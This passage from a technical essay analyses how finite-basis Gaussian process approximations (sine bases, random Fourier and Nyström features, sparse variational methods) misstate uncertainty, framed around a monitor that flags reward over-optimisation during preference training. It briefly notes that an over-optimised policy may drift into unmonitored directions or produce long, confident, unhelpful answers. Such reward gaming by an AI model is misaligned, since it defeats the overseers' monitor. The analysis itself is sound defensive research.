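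With data between −1 and 1 and the squared-exponential kernel from the earlier example (length-scale 0.3, L = 1.5, nine waves), about 0.5% of the prior variance is above the cut-off frequency, so the second term is 0.009. Moving the walls out to L = 3 halves the first term, but with nine waves it also halves the cut-off frequency, and the second term rises to 0.31. So the number of waves, m, has to grow faster than L. Solin and Särkkä prove that the kernel error goes to zero if L and m/L both go to infinity, and that the posterior mean and variance then converge too.

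The first term makes the bound useless in this example. The proof gives an explicit value for E, about 9 here, so E/L is about 6, while the kernel never exceeds 1. Getting E/L below 0.01 would take L = 900 and 5,400 waves to keep the same cut-off. The walls actually change this kernel by at most 0.004 anywhere in the data range, because their effect falls off as fast as the kernel does, which is faster than 1/L.

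*Uniform approximation of common Gaussian process kernels using equispaced Fourier grids* (Barnett, Greengard and Rachh, 2023) gives a sharper analysis of a very similar basis, made of complex exponentials at evenly spaced frequencies. Even spacing makes the approximate kernel repeat at regular intervals, and the overlap between copies is the counterpart of the wall effect. The paper proves, with explicit constants, that this overlap shrinks exponentially for the squared-exponential kernel. In one dimension, for the same data and length-scale, its rule guarantees a kernel error below 0.01 with 15 functions, which roughly agrees with practice.

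### More dimensions

With m₁ waves in each of d dimensions, the basis contains m = m₁^d products, and the bound becomes

|k(x,x') − k_m(x,x')| ≤ Ed/L + (1/π^d) ∫ S(ω) dω, integrating over all ω with ‖ω‖ ≥ πm₁/(2L),

where L is now half the shortest side of the box. The wall term grows in proportion to d, since each dimension adds a pair of walls. The second term is now 2^d times the share of prior variance beyond the cut-off.

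The table assumes four waves per dimension and a kernel smooth enough that the four waves keep 99% of the prior variance in each dimension. For the squared-exponential kernel, this means a length-scale of at least 0.41 L. The last column leaves out the wall term.

| Dimensions | Basis functions | Prior variance kept | Second term of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 16 | 98% | 0.14 |
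| 4 | 256 | 96% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 90% | 780 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 37% | 10³⁰ |
| 4,096 | 10²⁴⁶⁶ | almost none | 10¹²³³ |

In four or more dimensions, the bound exceeds the largest possible error in the kernel. The approximation is more accurate than the bound guarantees, since it retains 90% of the prior variance in ten dimensions. But this takes a million basis functions, which would require a 4 TB matrix.

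Greengard and O'Neil (2021), in *Efficient reduced-rank methods for Gaussian processes with eigenfunction expansions*, compute the basis with the smallest mean-square kernel error for a given m. Even this basis still needs m₁^d functions, and they put its practical limit at around three dimensions, or four for very smooth kernels.

Some of the products are also unnecessary, because a wave with a high frequency in every dimension carries almost no variance. Cheema and Rasmussen (2023), in *Integrated Variational Fourier Features for Fast Spatial Modelling with Gaussian Processes*, therefore keep only the frequencies inside a ball. In ten dimensions, capturing 90% of the variance takes roughly a fifth as many frequencies with a ball as with a full grid. The number still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Cheema and Rasmussen expect their method to perform poorly from about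 four dimensions.

### The claim of a 1/m rate

Solin and Särkkä argue that the exponential scaling is only apparent. They state that for the squared-exponential kernel, the error from truncating the sum falls faster than 1/m in any number of dimensions d, with constants that depend on d.

A 1/m rate is less reassuring than it looks, because m is the number of waves per dimension raised to the power d, the number of dimensions. Going from four waves per dimension to five multiplies m by 1.25 in one dimension and by 9.3 in ten.

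The proof also has a gap, because its error sum leaves out some of the products that the basis omits. The basis contains the products in which every wave number is at most m₁, so it omits any product with at least one wave number above m₁. The error sum in the paper's appendix includes only products in which *all* the wave numbers exceed m₁, and the theorem behind the 1/m claim integrates over the matching corner of frequency space. With nine waves per dimension in two dimensions, for example, the product of the tenth wave in one direction and the first in the other is missing from both the basis and the error sum.

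In one dimension, the corner contains all the omitted frequencies. In two, if each dimension loses 1% of its variance, the corner holds 0.01% of the total, but the basis omits about 2%. In ten, the corner holds a fraction 10⁻²⁰ of the total, and the basis omits 9.6%. The general bound above integrates over everything outside a ball, which includes all the omitted frequencies if the box is a cube. So that bound looks sound in form, even though the appendix derives it from the incomplete sum.

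The gap is easy to repair. The total omitted share is at most d times the share that one dimension loses, so for the squared-exponential kernel it falls roughly like

d · exp(−γ m^(2/d)), where γ = ½(πℓ/(2L))².

The published version has an extra factor of d inside the exponential. Barnett and colleagues count every omitted frequency for their own basis, and their exponent has no such factor. Their bound instead has a factor of 4^d in front, which they attribute partly to counting some frequencies more than once.

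For any fixed d, the corrected expression eventually falls faster than 1/m, so the claim holds in the limit. But with L = 1.5 and ℓ = 0.3 in ten dimensions, the error doesn't fall as steeply as 1/m until there are about ten waves per dimension, or about ten billion basis functions in total.

The error shrinks more slowly for rougher kernels such as the Matérn family, whose spectral density falls off as a power of the frequency rather than exponentially. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, Solin and Särkkä prove a rate that works out to m^(−2ν/d) with m basis functions in d dimensions. With ν = 5/2, halving the error takes 15% more basis functions in one dimension, four times as many in ten, and about a million times as many in a hundred. They point out that a smoother kernel restores the rate, but getting 1/m in a hundred dimensions takes ν = 50, which is practically the squared-exponential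 kernel. A developer would then be choosing a prior for computational convenience.

### Random Fourier features

The typical error of random Fourier features doesn't depend on the dimension at all. Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, work out the variance of the approximate kernel over the random draw. For the squared-exponential kernel with m paired cosines and sines, the standard deviation at distance r is

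(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)) / √m.

With 4,096 features it is 0.010 at one length-scale, and it levels off at the 0.016 already mentioned for distant inputs.

That is the error for one pair of inputs. A guarantee for all pairs at once is harder, because with so many pairs, some will have unusually large errors. Sutherland and Schneider prove a bound in which the required number of features grows a little faster than d/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed. If the inputs fill a region ten length-scales across, a 95% chance that no kernel value is off by more than 0.1 requires about 85,000 features in ten dimensions and 43 million in 4,096, according to their formula. This growth is far slower than exponential, but 43 million features is far more than a monitor could use.

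In experiments on an interval, the largest error shrank like 1/√m, as the theory predicts, but was well below the guaranteed bound. The experiments covered only one dimension because finding the largest error reliably requires a great deal of computation even in two.

### From the kernel to the error bar

A small kernel error doesn't automatically mean a small error in the posterior variance, because the variance formula combines n² kernel values. Suppose that no kernel value is off by more than ε, that the prior variance is 1 and that the noise variance is τ². The exact posterior variance is

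k(x\*,x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k\*.

The first term can be off by ε. The vector k\* has length at most √n and can be off by √n·ε, while the matrix K can be off by nε and the inverse has norm at most 1/τ². Adding up the possible errors gives

|error in the variance| ≤ ε (1 + n/τ²)²,

which for large n is about n²ε/τ⁴. Barnett and colleagues give a bound of the same form for the posterior mean.

If we treat each of the 62,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback as a measurement with noise variance 4, which is the value for a comparison that the model rates at 50%, the factor in front of ε is 240 million.

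A different argument gives a much smaller factor. The posterior variance is the smallest expected squared error that any weighted sum of the measurements can achieve as a prediction of f(x\*). For weights α₁, …, α_n, that expected error is

k(x\*,x\*) − 2αᵀk\* + αᵀ(K + τ²I)α.

Swapping one kernel for the other changes this expression by at most ε(1 + Σ|α_i|)². The noise alone contributes τ²Σα_i² to the expected error, and for the best weights the whole error is at most 1. It follows that Σα_i² ≤ 1/τ², and so Σ|α_i| ≤ √n/τ. The result is

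|error in the variance| ≤ ε (1 + √n/τ)².

For the same data, the factor drops from 240 million to about 16,000, which is still too large to give a useful guarantee for random features. With kernel errors of at most 0.016, the bound allows the variance to be wrong by 250, even though the error can't exceed 1 when the prior variance is 1. For the bound to guarantee a variance within 0.01 of the exact value, the kernel error must be below about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

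Smooth kernels in few dimensions can still reach this accuracy because their approximation error falls exponentially. The next table applies the rule from Barnett and colleagues to a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 0.3 and data between −1 and 1 in every dimension.

| Dimensions | Functions for a kernel error below 0.01 | Functions for a variance error below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 |
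| 2 | 289 | 729 |
| 3 | 6,859 | 24,389 |
| 4 | 194,481 | 923,521 |
| 10 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

A developer who can describe responses with two or three numbers can therefore get a guarantee for the approximation with a reasonable amount of computation. In ten dimensions, the posterior convergence theorem still holds, but no basis of practical size comes near the accuracy required for the guarantee. The requirement is somewhat stricter for comparisons, because the covariance between two reward differences combines four kernel values, and errors of up to ε in each can add up to 4ε.

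The bound grows with n partly because the actual error does. Suppose 62,000 inputs all lie far from one another and from a new input. The exact variance at the new input stays at 1. With 4,096 random features, each kernel value is off by only about 0.016, but these errors add up, and the approximate variance is about 0.2. The bound overstates the error, but a larger dataset does need a more accurate kernel approximation.

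Other analyses reach similar conclusions. Sutherland and Schneider's bound for predictions does not depend on n, but only because they let the regularisation grow in proportion to n. With a fixed noise variance, it becomes the n² bound for the mean. *Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization for Arbitrary Uncertain Inputs* (2023) adds terms in n√ε and n²ε to the confidence band when the kernel values are inexact. In *Provably Reliable Large-Scale Sampling from Gaussian Processes*, Stephenson, Allison and Pyzer-Knapp (2022) show that a number of random features of order n² log n is sufficient to make a sample of n function values practically indistinguishable from an exact one. For 62,000 inputs that is about 4 × 10¹⁰ features, which would take more computation than the exact method. In their experiments, fewer features were enough at every sample size and length-scale they tried.

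A developer could widen the error bar to allow for the kernel error instead of shrinking that error. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) gives a method that adds nε to the noise variance, where n is the number of measurements and ε is the kernel error. The method also enlarges the posterior standard deviation and adds an offset that depends on the measured values. The resulting interval contains the true function with the specified probability, given bounds on the noise and the function's complexity. But with 62,000 measurements and a kernel error of 0.016, the noise variance rises from 4 to about 970. The interval would be valid but far too wide to separate ordinary responses from strange ones.

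All these results assume exact arithmetic. Barnett and colleagues show that the condition number of the matrix a developer must invert may reach about n/τ². This number measures how much rounding errors can grow, and in their one-dimensional tests it was roughly half that limit. The limit is about 15,500 for 62,000 comparisons, which means a four-byte number can lose four of its seven digits of accuracy. For the 26 million pairs behind the Skywork models, the limit is 6.5 million and nearly all seven digits can be lost, so a developer should build and invert the matrix with eight-byte numbers.

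### Sparse variational processes

Sparse variational Gaussian processes, another family of approximations, have a guarantee that suits a monitor better. They summarise the data with m "inducing variables", such as the function's values at m chosen inputs, and fit the summary by minimising the KL divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors over functions. They also keep the prior variance that the summary doesn't account for, so the error bar returns to its full width far from the inducing points.

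*Rates of Convergence for Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Regression* (Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2019) proves that this divergence can become arbitrarily small, with high probability, while m grows more slowly than n. For the squared-exponential kernel and normally distributed inputs, m of order (log n)^d is enough.

A divergence of 0.01 between the approximate and exact distributions over functions guarantees that the approximate variance is within about 20% of the exact variance at *every* input, even far from the data. A plain finite basis can't have this kind of guarantee. With m basis functions, the function's values at more than m inputs always satisfy a linear equation. Under a squared-exponential process, that equation holds with probability zero, so the divergence is infinite for any m.

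However, the dimension d is still an exponent in the bound. With n = 62,000 comparisons, log n is about 11. Ignoring constants, (log n)^d is 122 in two dimensions, about 15,000 in four and 164,000 in five, which is more than the number of comparisons. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) adds lower bounds on the number of inducing variables, so better proofs can't remove all of this growth with dimension.

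Cheema and Rasmussen quote the inequality behind these results. If the observations come from the assumed process, the expected divergence is at most t/τ², where τ² is the noise variance and t is the prior variance that the inducing variables miss, summed over all training inputs. To guarantee an expected divergence below 0.01 for 62,000 inputs with noise variance 4, the inducing variables must miss no more than 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the prior variance per input on average. The bound for a plain basis is derived differently but requires almost the same accuracy.

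### What the bounds leave out

All these theorems compare the approximation with the exact Gaussian process, whose kernel may be wrong. If the true reward changes sharply over distances shorter than the kernel's length-scale, the exact error bar is too narrow, and an accurate approximation reproduces it. A length-scale that is too short is safer. According to *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, the squared-exponential kernel still gives valid bounds in that case, although they may be wide.

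Even with a reasonable prior, an interval that matches the exact posterior may not contain the true function as often as it should. Nieman, Szabo and van Zanten (2022), in *Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression*, study this for approximations built from a limited number of frequencies and find both guarantees and limits. *Pointwise uncertainty quantification for sparse variational Gaussian process regression* (2023) gives the most precise result, for a Brownian-motion prior. It determines exactly when intervals at a single input are conservative and when they are overconfident, given enough inducing variables and data. It also gives a condition under which the approximate intervals cover the truth at least as often as the exact ones, so a closer match to the exact process is not always better. But Brownian motion is a much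 simpler case than rewards over text.

The embedding may also discard information. If the network maps a good response and a subtly broken one to the same vector, the difference between their rewards has zero variance under the exact process and every approximation to it. No theorem about kernels can reveal this problem, because the kernel's only input is the embedding.

Inputs outside the box are another problem. The sine waves repeat with a period of 4L, so the basis can't distinguish an input from another exactly two box-widths away. Solin and Särkkä consider the effects of the walls minor because, outside the data, a Gaussian process only returns to its prior mean and variance anyway. That is reasonable for prediction, but a training monitor depends on that return to the prior variance.

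The results for the posterior assume Gaussian noise, but annotators supply choices. Cheema and Rasmussen limit their analysis to the Gaussian case, and the 2020 study of sparse variational inference lists other kinds of data as future work. For the Bradley-Terry model, the Laplace approximation adds another error that none of these bounds include.

### Ways round high dimension

A developer who wants a basis with guarantees has to either reduce thousands of dimensions to a handful or make an assumption under which most of the basis functions are unnecessary.

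The simplest way is to project the embedding onto a few components. Greengard and O'Neil suggest combining their method with a low-dimensional approximation of the data. With three components, the guarantees above apply in full, but only to the projected problem, and the error bar excludes uncertainty from the discarded directions. Principal component analysis, the usual choice, keeps the directions in which the training responses vary most. This seems risky for a monitor, because an over-optimised policy may well move in directions where those responses hardly varied. Projecting onto directions that predict reward has a similar weakness, because we can estimate those directions only from the responses that people compared.

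Additive kernels keep every coordinate but assume that the reward is a sum of functions that each depend on one coordinate. The basis then needs d·m₁ functions instead of m₁^d. With nine waves in each of 4,096 dimensions, it has 36,864 functions, and the matrix takes up about 5 GB, which is manageable. Cheema and Rasmussen mention additive kernels as the way to avoid exponential growth, if the assumption is acceptable.

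Under the additivity assumption, a monitor can detect new values of a coordinate but not new combinations of familiar values. Suppose one coordinate measures length and another measures confidence, and the data include a short hesitant answer, a long hesitant one and a short confident one, each with its reward measured with noise variance 0.01. Under an additive kernel, the reward of a long confident answer equals the long hesitant reward plus the short confident reward minus the short hesitant reward, so its posterior variance is at most 0.03. A squared-exponential kernel on both coordinates together would leave that variance close to 1 if the answers are several length-scales apart. The low variance is a problem for a monitor because long, confident, unhelpful answers are among the standard examples of over-optimisation.

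Sparse grids are a compromise between a full grid and an additive kernel. *Lengthscale-informed sparse grids for kernel methods in high dimensions* (2025) adapts the grid to the length-scale in each dimension and proves a bound on the posterior standard deviation. Such a grid can be small if the function varies slowly in most directions. However, the bound applies only when the training inputs lie on the grid. It doesn't apply to preference data, because nobody can choose responses whose embeddings fall exactly on the grid points.

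The last option is to map the inputs onto a sphere and use spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine waves. Cheema and Rasmussen describe this approach, which assumes that the covariance depends only on the angle between two inputs. If the mapping rescales every embedding to length 1, the monitor also ignores the embedding's length. Cheema and Rasmussen consider a single length-scale for all directions too restrictive, and in their experiments they could get the method to learn sensible settings only when the number of features was very small.

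The number of harmonics grows as a power of the dimension, not exponentially. In ten dimensions, there are 2,717 harmonics up to degree five, which is manageable. In 4,096 dimensions, there is one harmonic of degree zero, 4,096 of degree one and 8.4 million of degree two, so a developer with room for a few thousand functions has to stop at degree one. The degree-one harmonics are the coordinates of the rescaled embedding, so the result is a linear reward head with a constant added, much like the Bayesian last layer. That head involves no truncation, so all the theorems in this area hold for it trivially. How good its error bar is depends entirely on the embedding and on the assumption that reward is linear in it.

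## Where finite bases understate uncertainty

The bounds on the kernel error limit how far an approximate error bar can be from the exact one, but they don't show whether it is too wide or too narrow. The difference matters for a training monitor because an error bar that is too wide causes a false alarm, while one that is too narrow hides a problem. Finite bases mostly make error bars too narrow. Leaving terms out of the sum lowers the variance, and so do the walls of the box. A large dataset can also lower it at inputs unlike any in the data.

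### Terms left out of the sum

Before any data arrive, a Gaussian process built from sine waves has the variance

Var[f(x)] = S(ω₁)φ₁(x)² + S(ω₂)φ₂(x)² + …

Each term is a prior variance times a square, so none is negative, and stopping after m waves can only lower the total.

The same is true after training. The posterior variance is still the smallest expected squared error over all choices of the weights α₁, …, α_n on the measurements, and for sine waves that error is

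Σ_j S(ω_j) (φ_j(x) − Σ_i α_i φ_j(x_i))² + τ² Σ_i α_i².

With the same box and the same data, m waves never give a wider error bar than the full series. For any choice of weights, dropping waves removes non-negative terms from the error, so the smallest achievable error can't rise.

In the one-dimensional example with nine waves, the omitted waves account for about 0.5% of the prior variance, which hardly matters. With four waves per dimension, they account for about 10% in ten dimensions and 63% in a hundred. Training can increase the fraction of the variance that is missing, because high-frequency waves have small prior variances and noisy data determine them last. If the data reduce the variance of the ten-dimensional basis from 0.90 to 0.01, the omitted waves may still have most of their 0.10, in which case the reported variance would be about a tenth of the correct value.

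A developer can multiply all the prior variances by a constant so that they add up to the correct total. This fixes the starting value, but the extra variance goes to the low-frequency waves, which the data determine about as quickly as before.

Plain Nyström features have the same bias, because the part of the kernel they leave out is itself a valid kernel with non-negative variance. Random Fourier features don't have this bias, since a random draw can make a kernel value too high or too low. Paired cosines and sines still give the correct prior variance. With a single randomly shifted cosine per frequency, the prior variance is typically off by 0.7/√m, or 0.011 for m = 4,096, and is too high about half the time.

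### The walls of the box

The prior variance of the Laplacian basis falls to zero at the walls. To see how far inside them the effect reaches, apply the identity sin²(a) = ½(1 − cos 2a):

Var[f(x)] = (1/2L) Σ S(ω_j) − (1/2L) Σ S(ω_j) cos(2ω_j(x + L)).

With many waves and a box much wider than the length-scale, this difference approaches k(0) − k(2δ), where δ is the distance from x to the nearest wall and k(r) is the kernel at distance r. The wall acts like a mirror: the basis forces the function to take opposite values at x and at its mirror image, which is 2δ away. For the squared-exponential kernel with prior variance 1, the result is

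Var[f(x)] ≈ 1 − exp(−2δ²/ℓ²).

With several input dimensions, the prior variance is the product of one such factor per dimension. The last column of the table is for an input equally close to a wall in all ten dimensions.

| Distance inside the wall | Share of true prior variance, one dimension | Share, ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 length-scales | 39% | 0.01% |
| 1 length-scale | 86% | 23% |
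| 1.5 length-scales | 99% | 89% |
| 2 length-scales | 99.97% | 99.7% |

A margin of two length-scales therefore solves the problem inside the box. It adds little computation in one dimension. But doubling the width of the box at the same cut-off frequency doubles the number of waves in every dimension, so in ten dimensions the basis becomes 1,024 times larger.

Solin and Särkkä measured the trade-off in one dimension. They simulated 100 measurements between −1 and 1 from a process with length-scale 1, moved the walls from 1 out to 10, and compared the approximate posterior with the exact one at ten evenly spaced points. For each basis size, the divergence between the two had a single minimum, because walls that were too close distorted the result and walls that were too far away made the waves too coarse. Even five waves gave a mean squared error of only about 10⁻⁵ in the posterior mean when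 the walls stood one to two length-scales beyond the data. This is reassuring about predictions, but a developer can't infer much about the variance outside the data from the accuracy of a posterior mean.

Past the wall, the problem gets worse. Substituting x = L + δ into the formula for the waves gives

φ_j(L + δ) = −φ_j(L − δ)

for every j. So the function outside the box is an upside-down copy of the function inside, with exactly the same variance. Take data between −1 and 1, walls at ±1.5 and a length-scale of 0.3. An input at 3 is more than six length-scales from the nearest measurement, so its exact variance is 1. The basis gives it the variance of its mirror image at 0, in the middle of the data. Every input from 2 to 4 has a mirror image inside the data range. A response could be very unusual and still get the error bar of a typical one, together with the negative of that typical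 response's reward.

Solin and Särkkä mention that other boundary conditions are possible. Cosines that are flat at the walls would change the minus sign in the variance formula to a plus, giving 1 + exp(−2δ²/ℓ²). The variance at the wall is then twice its true value, which overstates uncertainty instead of understating it. But the functions outside the box still repeat those inside, now without the change of sign, so a distant input can still get a low variance.

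The simplest remedy is a range check. If any coordinate falls outside the box or within 1.5 length-scales of a wall, the monitor can report the full prior variance instead of the computed one. This takes two comparisons per coordinate. The check would miss an unusual response whose few retained coordinates are all ordinary.

### Variance starvation

Even if the prior variance is correct everywhere, enough data will determine all m weights and leave little variance at any input.

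The effect is easiest to quantify at the training inputs. Averaging the posterior variance over them gives

(τ²/n) · [e₁/(e₁ + τ²) + … + e_m/(e_m + τ²)],

where e₁, …, e_m are the eigenvalues of Λ^(1/2) ΦᵀΦ Λ^(1/2). They measure how much the data reveal about each of m independent combinations of weights. Each fraction is between 0 and 1, and their sum, the effective dimension, roughly counts the combinations that the data have determined. It can't exceed m, so the average variance is at most τ²m/n. For m = 4,096 functions, n = 62,000 measurements and noise variance 0.1, that is 0.007.

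For comparisons that the reward model rates at 50%, the noise variance is 4 and the limit on the average variance of a reward difference is 0.26. With 26 million such comparisons, the limit falls to 0.0006, a standard deviation of about 0.025, which changes a predicted preference of 50% by less than one percentage point. This limit applies to any basis of 4,096 functions, including a reward model's last layer.

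The exact process obeys the same formula, but with n eigenvalues instead of m, so its average variance at the training inputs can be as high as τ². A low variance there can still be correct. If the function is smooth and the inputs lie close together, the exact process may also need only a few hundred directions, and the finite basis then loses little. If the inputs are all far apart, each measurement gives information about only one value of the function. With noise variance 0.1, the exact variance at each training input is then 0.09, at least 13 times the highest average variance possible with 4,096 basis functions.

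Inputs far from the data are a more serious matter. Take weights with prior variance 1, and let s be the smallest eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, which measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction. Then at every input

Var[f(x)] ≤ τ² ‖φ(x)‖² / s.

Paired Fourier features have length 1 at every input, so the limit is the same next to the data as it is a thousand length-scales away. If new data keep covering all directions, s grows in proportion to n and the variance shrinks like 1/n everywhere. Under the exact process with a squared-exponential kernel, the variance far from the data stays at 1 however large n is.

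For random Fourier features and training inputs that all lie far apart, a standard result about random matrices gives the size of the collapse. The variance v at a new, distant input approximately satisfies

1/v = 1 + (n/m)/(τ² + v).

The table applies this formula to 4,096 features. The exact variance is 1 in every row.

| Measurements | Reported variance, noise variance 0.1 | Reported variance, noise variance 4 |
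|---|---|---|
| 410 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 2,048 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 4,096 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| 20,480 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 62,000 | 0.007 | 0.22 |

The decline is gradual and starts well before n reaches m. It is slower for comparisons because each one provides little information. Real embeddings cluster, so fewer directions are well covered and the collapse should come later than in the table.

More features would help, but their number would have to grow in proportion to the data. In this example, keeping the reported variance above 0.9 with 62,000 comparisons requires about 114,000 features. The matrix would then take up 52 GB, more than three times the memory of the exact process.

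### What regression experiments found

*Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces* (Wang, Gehring and colleagues, 2017) is the source of the name "variance starvation". They drew a one-dimensional function from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, took measurements between −10 and 0.5, and fitted a model with 1,000 Fourier features. The error bars were reasonable with 100 measurements, visibly worse with 1,000 measurements, and very small compared with the predictions with 5,000. The exact Gaussian process gave sensible error bars on the same 5,000 points.

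Predictions stayed fairly accurate near the data, but away from it both the mean and the error bars became inaccurate. Wang and colleagues define starvation as a variance that is too small relative to the mean. A starved model may therefore predict extreme values with small error bars, which is worse than predicting zero with small error bars. However, the evidence is a plot of one function, with no measurement of coverage.

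Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, saw the effect start earlier. With 2,000 features, the fit to four measurements looked fine, but with 1,000 measurements the predictions away from the data had begun to deteriorate. They then ran 64 trials per setting, with initial bases of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 features. In each trial they drew 100,000 samples from the approximate posterior at 1,024 test inputs and measured their distance from the exact posterior. The error tended to grow as the number of measurements rose relative to the number of features, and it was worse in higher dimensions, where randomly placed test inputs lie farther from the data.

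Their explanation is that Fourier features suit a process that behaves the same everywhere, as the prior does. The posterior is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere, and a sum of waves that extend over the whole space represents that contrast inefficiently.

In low dimensions, choosing frequencies more carefully can reduce this problem. Li, Balakirsky and Mak (2023), in *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*, compared random frequencies with several deterministic rules. On a toy problem with 5,000 training points, random features and one common rule, Gauss-Hermite, understated uncertainty where data were sparse. Another rule, Gauss-Legendre, did slightly better. They then tested predictions on five segments held out from a record of solar irradiance. Random features with 300 frequencies and Gauss-Legendre features with 70 both fitted the remaining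 data well, but their 95% intervals covered too little of the held-out data. Their own rule, which interpolates with cosines instead of polynomials, also used 70 frequencies and gave a posterior that looked identical to the exact one.

So starvation depends on the accuracy of the kernel as well as the number of functions. But the new rule needs a grid with (2K)^d/2 frequencies for K nodes per dimension in d dimensions, so, like the Laplacian basis, it suits only inputs with a few coordinates. Even in two dimensions, with 20,000 training points and a length-scale of 0.01, none of the methods that Li and colleagues tested matched the exact Gaussian process.

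*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (September 2026) reports the most recent experiment, which had a more encouraging result. Each of ten networks gets a fixed random function built from 1,024 Fourier features, and a second function is trained to cancel it at the training inputs. What remains away from those inputs is the uncertainty. On a one-dimensional function with three clusters of 50 measurements, the uncertainty stayed high between the clusters, whereas it collapsed for an ordinary ensemble and for networks with a conventional random prior. However, the experiment had far fewer measurements (150) than features (1,024), so it doesn't test the case where starvation occurs.

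The same paper also used eight standard regression datasets, holding out the middle third of the data along one input dimension. The task was to separate ordinary test points from held-out points with unusually large errors, scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fourier features with the best length-scale averaged 0.844, against 0.734 for the ordinary ensemble, though their uncertainty correlated less with the size of the error, at 0.176 against 0.304. Some of these datasets have many more than 1,024 rows, so starvation was possible there. But AUROC depends only on the order of the error bars, so the score would be the same if all of them shrank by a factor of a hundred.

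### Adding back the missing variance

When an approximation starts from a known kernel, the developer can calculate how much prior variance is missing at any input and add it back. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, do this for Nyström features but not for Fourier features. For Fourier features they use the usual finite-basis variance. For Nyström features, with weights of prior variance 1, they use

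k(x,x) − φ(x)ᵀφ(x) + τ² φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + τ²I)⁻¹φ(x).

The residual, k(x,x) − φ(x)ᵀφ(x), is the prior variance that the features leave out. Nyström features need it badly. Take one measurement with noise variance 0.1 and one inducing point at the same place:

| Distance from the measurement | Nyström without residual | Nyström with residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 length-scale | 0.03 | 0.67 |
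| 2 length-scales | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| 3 length-scales | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

Without the residual, the error bar shrinks with distance. With it, the variance equals that of the exact process in this example.

Testing on held-out points from the same range as the training data can miss this defect. Solin and Särkkä ran such a test on several approximations fitted to 256 simulated points. Nyström features without the residual seemed to beat the exact Gaussian process on log loss, which they attribute to the smaller predicted variances. Including the residual left the mean predictions the same and changed only the variances, and therefore the log loss.

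The correction is cheap, since φ(x)ᵀφ(x) takes about 2m operations, or 8,192 for m = 4,096. But it replaces only variance that was missing from the prior, so its value depends on the basis:

| Basis and input | Residual | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Nyström, far from all inducing points | close to 1 | restores the full error bar |
| Sine waves, at the wall | 1 | restores the prior variance there |
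| Sine waves, at a mirror image of the data | close to 0 | none |
| Paired Fourier features, anywhere | 0 | none |

The last row follows from cos² + sin² = 1, which gives Fourier features exactly the right variance at the start. They lose that variance during training, so the residual does not correct variance starvation.

Even for Nyström features, the corrected variance can be too low or too high. Suppose there is one inducing point, and all the measurements are at an input whose kernel value with that point is 0.6. The approximation treats the function at that input as exactly 0.6 times its value at the inducing point, so with enough data the variance at the inducing point goes to zero. The exact variance there never falls below 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The approximate variance can also be too high, because a measurement far from every inducing point has no effect. The variance at that measurement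 stays at 1, although the exact variance would be 0.09. Placing the inducing points throughout the training data reduces both errors.

The FIC variant can overstate the variance of reward differences because it adds the residual to each input separately, as if the missing parts were independent. For two nearly identical responses far from the data, it gives their difference a variance of about 2, when the correct value is close to zero. Calculating the residual for the pair, including the covariance k(x,x') − φ(x)ᵀφ(x'), corrects this and takes one more kernel value and one more inner product.

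Sparse variational processes include the residual, and variational Fourier features combine them with sine and cosine waves. Solin and Särkkä compared their own method, a plain sine basis, with variational Fourier features on 5.9 million flight delays, using an additive kernel over eight inputs. On a laptop, their method took 41 seconds and variational Fourier features took 265. Both had an average log loss of 1.324. The test flights were a random third of the data, so the comparison shows how much extra computing time the residual takes but not how much it helps far from the training data.

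Wang and colleagues addressed variance starvation by splitting the input space into regions and fitting a separate model in each, so that every model has more features than measurements. With 62,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, this requires at least 16 regions and 1.1 GB of matrices, which is manageable. Each model is fitted without the data from neighbouring regions, so its error bars are likely to be too wide near the borders. A developer would also have to keep all the responses to a prompt in one region, because separate models provide no covariance between their rewards.

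### Sampling whole functions

Wilson and colleagues avoid starvation by using one basis for the prior and another for the data. They start from Matheron's rule, an old result from geostatistics, which turns a random draw from the prior into a draw from the posterior:

posterior draw(x) = f(x) + k(x,X)(K + τ²I)⁻¹(t − f(X) − ε).

Here f is a random function from the prior, X is the set of training inputs, t contains the measured values, and ε is a fresh draw of the measurement noise. The second term corrects f where it differs from the data. This term is a sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs, so it approaches zero far from all of them, leaving a draw from the prior with its full variance.

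This method needs random Fourier features only for f, and they represent the prior well. For large datasets, m inducing points can replace the n training inputs in the correction. Wilson and colleagues prove that the expected error in the covariance is at most the error of the sparse approximation plus a term that shrinks like 1/√ℓ, where ℓ here is the number of Fourier features. In their tests, this method used the same total number of basis functions as the starved method, and its error stayed level or fell as data accumulated.

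The method can also handle comparisons, because it works with any approximate posterior over the function's values at the inducing points. To get an error bar, a monitor would evaluate many random functions at each response and measure their spread. With 200 functions, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 10%. For a 4,096-dimensional embedding, 4,096 Fourier features and 4,096 inducing points, this takes around 5 × 10⁷ operations per response, a tiny fraction of the reward model's forward pass. The variance of a reward difference needs no extra formula, since each random function gives both rewards.

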